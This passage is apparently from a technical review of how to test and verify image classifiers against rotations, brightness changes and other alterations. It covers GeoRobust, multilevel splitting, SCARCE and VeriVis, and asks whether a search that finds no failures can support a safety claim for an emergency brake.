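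With all three alterations combined, GeoRobust rated the network ResNet50 as robust on 46 per cent of photographs. A grid search also found no failure on 46 per cent, while random search found none on 49 per cent. Since the failures from the grid search are real, random search must have missed failures on at least 3 per cent of the photographs. GeoRobust's rating is an estimate, not a proof, because it uses measured slopes. It also leaves many photographs undecided. For the network Swin, it found no failure on 34.6 per cent of photographs but rated only 13.2 per cent as robust.

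It is possible to prove that a region contains no failures when the generation function is simple enough to analyse. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) computes guaranteed limits on every pixel's value when an image is rotated, scaled, sheared or shifted, and settles up to 32 per cent more test cases than earlier methods. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives such limits from an exact formula linking the camera's position to the pixels, and uses them to find weaknesses in a runway classifier. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes them for scenes built from many soft coloured blobs (Gaussian splats), over a continuous range of camera positions.

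These limits describe the pictures, so a second program must still prove that the network labels all of them correctly. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, such programs generally handle only networks of modest size. Any further processing must also not be too sensitive to small changes in its input. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) applies GeoRobust to a system that calculates an object's position from key points in a picture, and notes that this calculation can become extremely sensitive when, for example, the key points lie in one plane.

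### Estimating very rare failures

If failures are very rare, plain random sampling will usually find none. *Multilevel splitting* instead approaches them in stages. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) adapted this method to neural networks.

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and score each by how close it comes to failure.
2. Keep the closest tenth, and copy them at random until there are 10,000 again.
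3. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it further from failure than the current cut-off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the inputs fail.

Each round of selection multiplies the estimated failure rate by one tenth. If the search takes six rounds and 30 per cent of the final inputs fail, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10 million. Plain sampling would need about 10 million inputs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure at that rate. If there are no failures, the procedure would never end, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen threshold and report zero.

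One test of splitting used a network that predicts whether two cars will collide and came with 500 requirements. The network was small enough that exact methods had already shown that 172 of the requirements could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Plain sampling, with 10 billion inputs per requirement, missed the violations of 8. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

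Those eight cases show that a search can find no failures even when failures exist. By the formula above, 10 billion samples without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in 10 billion, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that bound. Failures that rare may not matter if inputs arise by chance, but Webb and colleagues caution that the method may be unsuitable when an adversary is looking for the single worst input.

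Splitting can also miss failures that are not especially rare. It relies on scores that worsen gradually on the way to a failure, so it would probably miss one surrounded by confident correct answers, perhaps including the isolated error that Dreossi and colleagues found in Inception-v3. If there are several separate failure regions, the copies may all end up near one of them. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, try to prevent this by keeping inputs in several directions at every stage. Subset simulation is another name for this family of methods. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also addresses separate regions, and warns that too few samples at any stage can make the estimate very inaccurate.

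Someone also has to choose the score. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaced a hand-designed score with one learned from examples of failures and successes. In a test on 100 handwritten digits, the classifier failed on an average of 0.40 per cent of a million random alterations of each digit. Standard subset simulation estimated 0.96 per cent, while SCARCE's estimates were all within about 0.001 percentage points of the rate found by random sampling.

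SCARCE is of little use after a search that finds no failures, though, because it needs known failures to learn from. Its mathematical guarantee also doesn't support a safety claim, because it only limits how far the method can overestimate the failure rate. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true rate, and an estimate of zero would meet that condition whatever the true rate was.

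Some samplers learn to generate failures directly, and their output needs the same caution. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34 per cent of the generated sensor errors led to a collision. That figure measures the sampler's efficiency, not how often the car would crash. The sampler also missed a few very rare kinds of crash that plain random simulation had found.

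### Checking every possible picture

A photograph can be rotated by infinitely many angles, but it has finitely many pixels, each with a whole-number position and colour, so many slightly different angles give the same picture after rounding. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool that uses this fact to test one setting for each distinct picture.

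Changing the brightness adds the same constant to every colour value. Only whole numbers from −255 to 255 need testing, so 511 settings cover every possible brightness change. In a rotation, each pixel moves along a circle, and the picture changes only when some pixel crosses the halfway line between two positions. VeriVis calculates the angles at which this happens and tests a picture for each.

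| Alteration of a 224 by 224 photograph | Settings to test | Time with the network VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 100 levels either way | 200 | 5 seconds |
| Shift, up to 10 pixels | 400 | 9 seconds |
| Contrast, from half to double | 32,512 | 4 minutes |
| Rotation, up to 2 degrees either way | 95,496 | 12 minutes |

If none of the tested settings changes the network's answer, no setting between them can either, and this conclusion doesn't require a Lipschitz constant. Pei and colleagues ran four of the checks that need less computation, including reflection and smoothing, on 100,000 photographs with the network MobileNet. On average, 31.7 per cent of the photographs passed a given check, while the network's ordinary accuracy was 70.7 per cent. The two figures measure different things because VeriVis compares each answer with the network's answer to the original photograph, so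 a network that calls a car "no car" at every brightness would pass.

The experiments also give reason to distrust less thorough searches. A gradient search over brightness found far fewer violations than a more thorough search, by a factor of up to 64.8. The brightness settings that caused violations also followed no obvious pattern, so correct answers at two settings were weak evidence about the settings between them.

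If VeriVis finds no failures, that proves there are none, but only for one photograph, one network and one kind of alteration. Combining alterations multiplies the number of pictures to check, and rotation with brightness would require about 19 million for each photograph, or 31 hours at VGG-19's speed. The count also depends on rounding each pixel to the nearest position. A program that blends neighbouring pixels would produce many more distinct pictures.

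For the emergency brake, this approach could cover a small part of the highway cube. A cut-out car of fixed size that moves sideways by whole pixels across a picture 1,000 pixels wide has at most 1,000 positions. With 511 brightness settings, that makes at most 511,000 pictures, which a network could label in under an hour at the same speed. Varying the car's distance as well would require a new set of pictures for every size at which the program can draw the car.

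### Can a clean search support a safety claim?

Researchers disagree about how much a tester may conclude from a search that finds no failures. Dreossi and colleagues present their search purely as a way to find faults. They write that "one cannot expect to prove system correctness" for systems with complicated physics and components whose workings are hidden. Their algorithm therefore stops either when it finds a failure of the whole system or when it runs out of resources.

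*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes a more permissive convention, in which a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure or if the estimated probability of failure is acceptably low. The paper applies such a search to a ship's collision-avoidance system, but states that searching for violations does not formally prove that a system is correct.

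Webb and colleagues make the best argument for allowing safety claims. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly never be perfect, and it will probably be too large to verify formally. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it is more useful to ask whether the failure probability is below an agreed threshold. On this view, someone still has to decide whether to sell the car, and refusing to conclude anything from 3 million random samples without a failure would throw away good evidence for that decision.

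A defender of pure fault-finding can object that the number depends entirely on the ranges, distribution and generator the tester picks, and that a poor choice of any of them makes a clean result more likely. But anyone who has the picture can check a failure. The objection is strongest against the first half of the convention that Sitorus and colleagues describe, "no failure in a finite search". It sets no minimum for the search, so more systems pass a weak search than a good one.

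A threshold on the failure probability is much easier to defend if the tester also reports the number of samples, their distribution and the generator. The claim is then about a stated set of simulated situations, and other people can dispute whether those resemble real roads. For the emergency brake, 299 pictures without a failure would be a very weak basis for selling the car, since a network that misses nearly 1 in 100 simulated cars could produce the same result.

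A clean adaptive search gives no such number, but a tester can measure how often the search finds failures that are known to exist. One way is to train several copies of the classifier with a deliberate blind spot, such as dark pictures of cars in the middle of the road, and run the same search on each. If the search finds the blind spot in 20 out of 20 independent runs, the formula for clean samples gives a detection rate of at least 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean result on the real classifier is then good evidence that it has no blind spot of that kind and size. If the search succeeds in only 5 of the 20 runs, a clean result is weak evidence.
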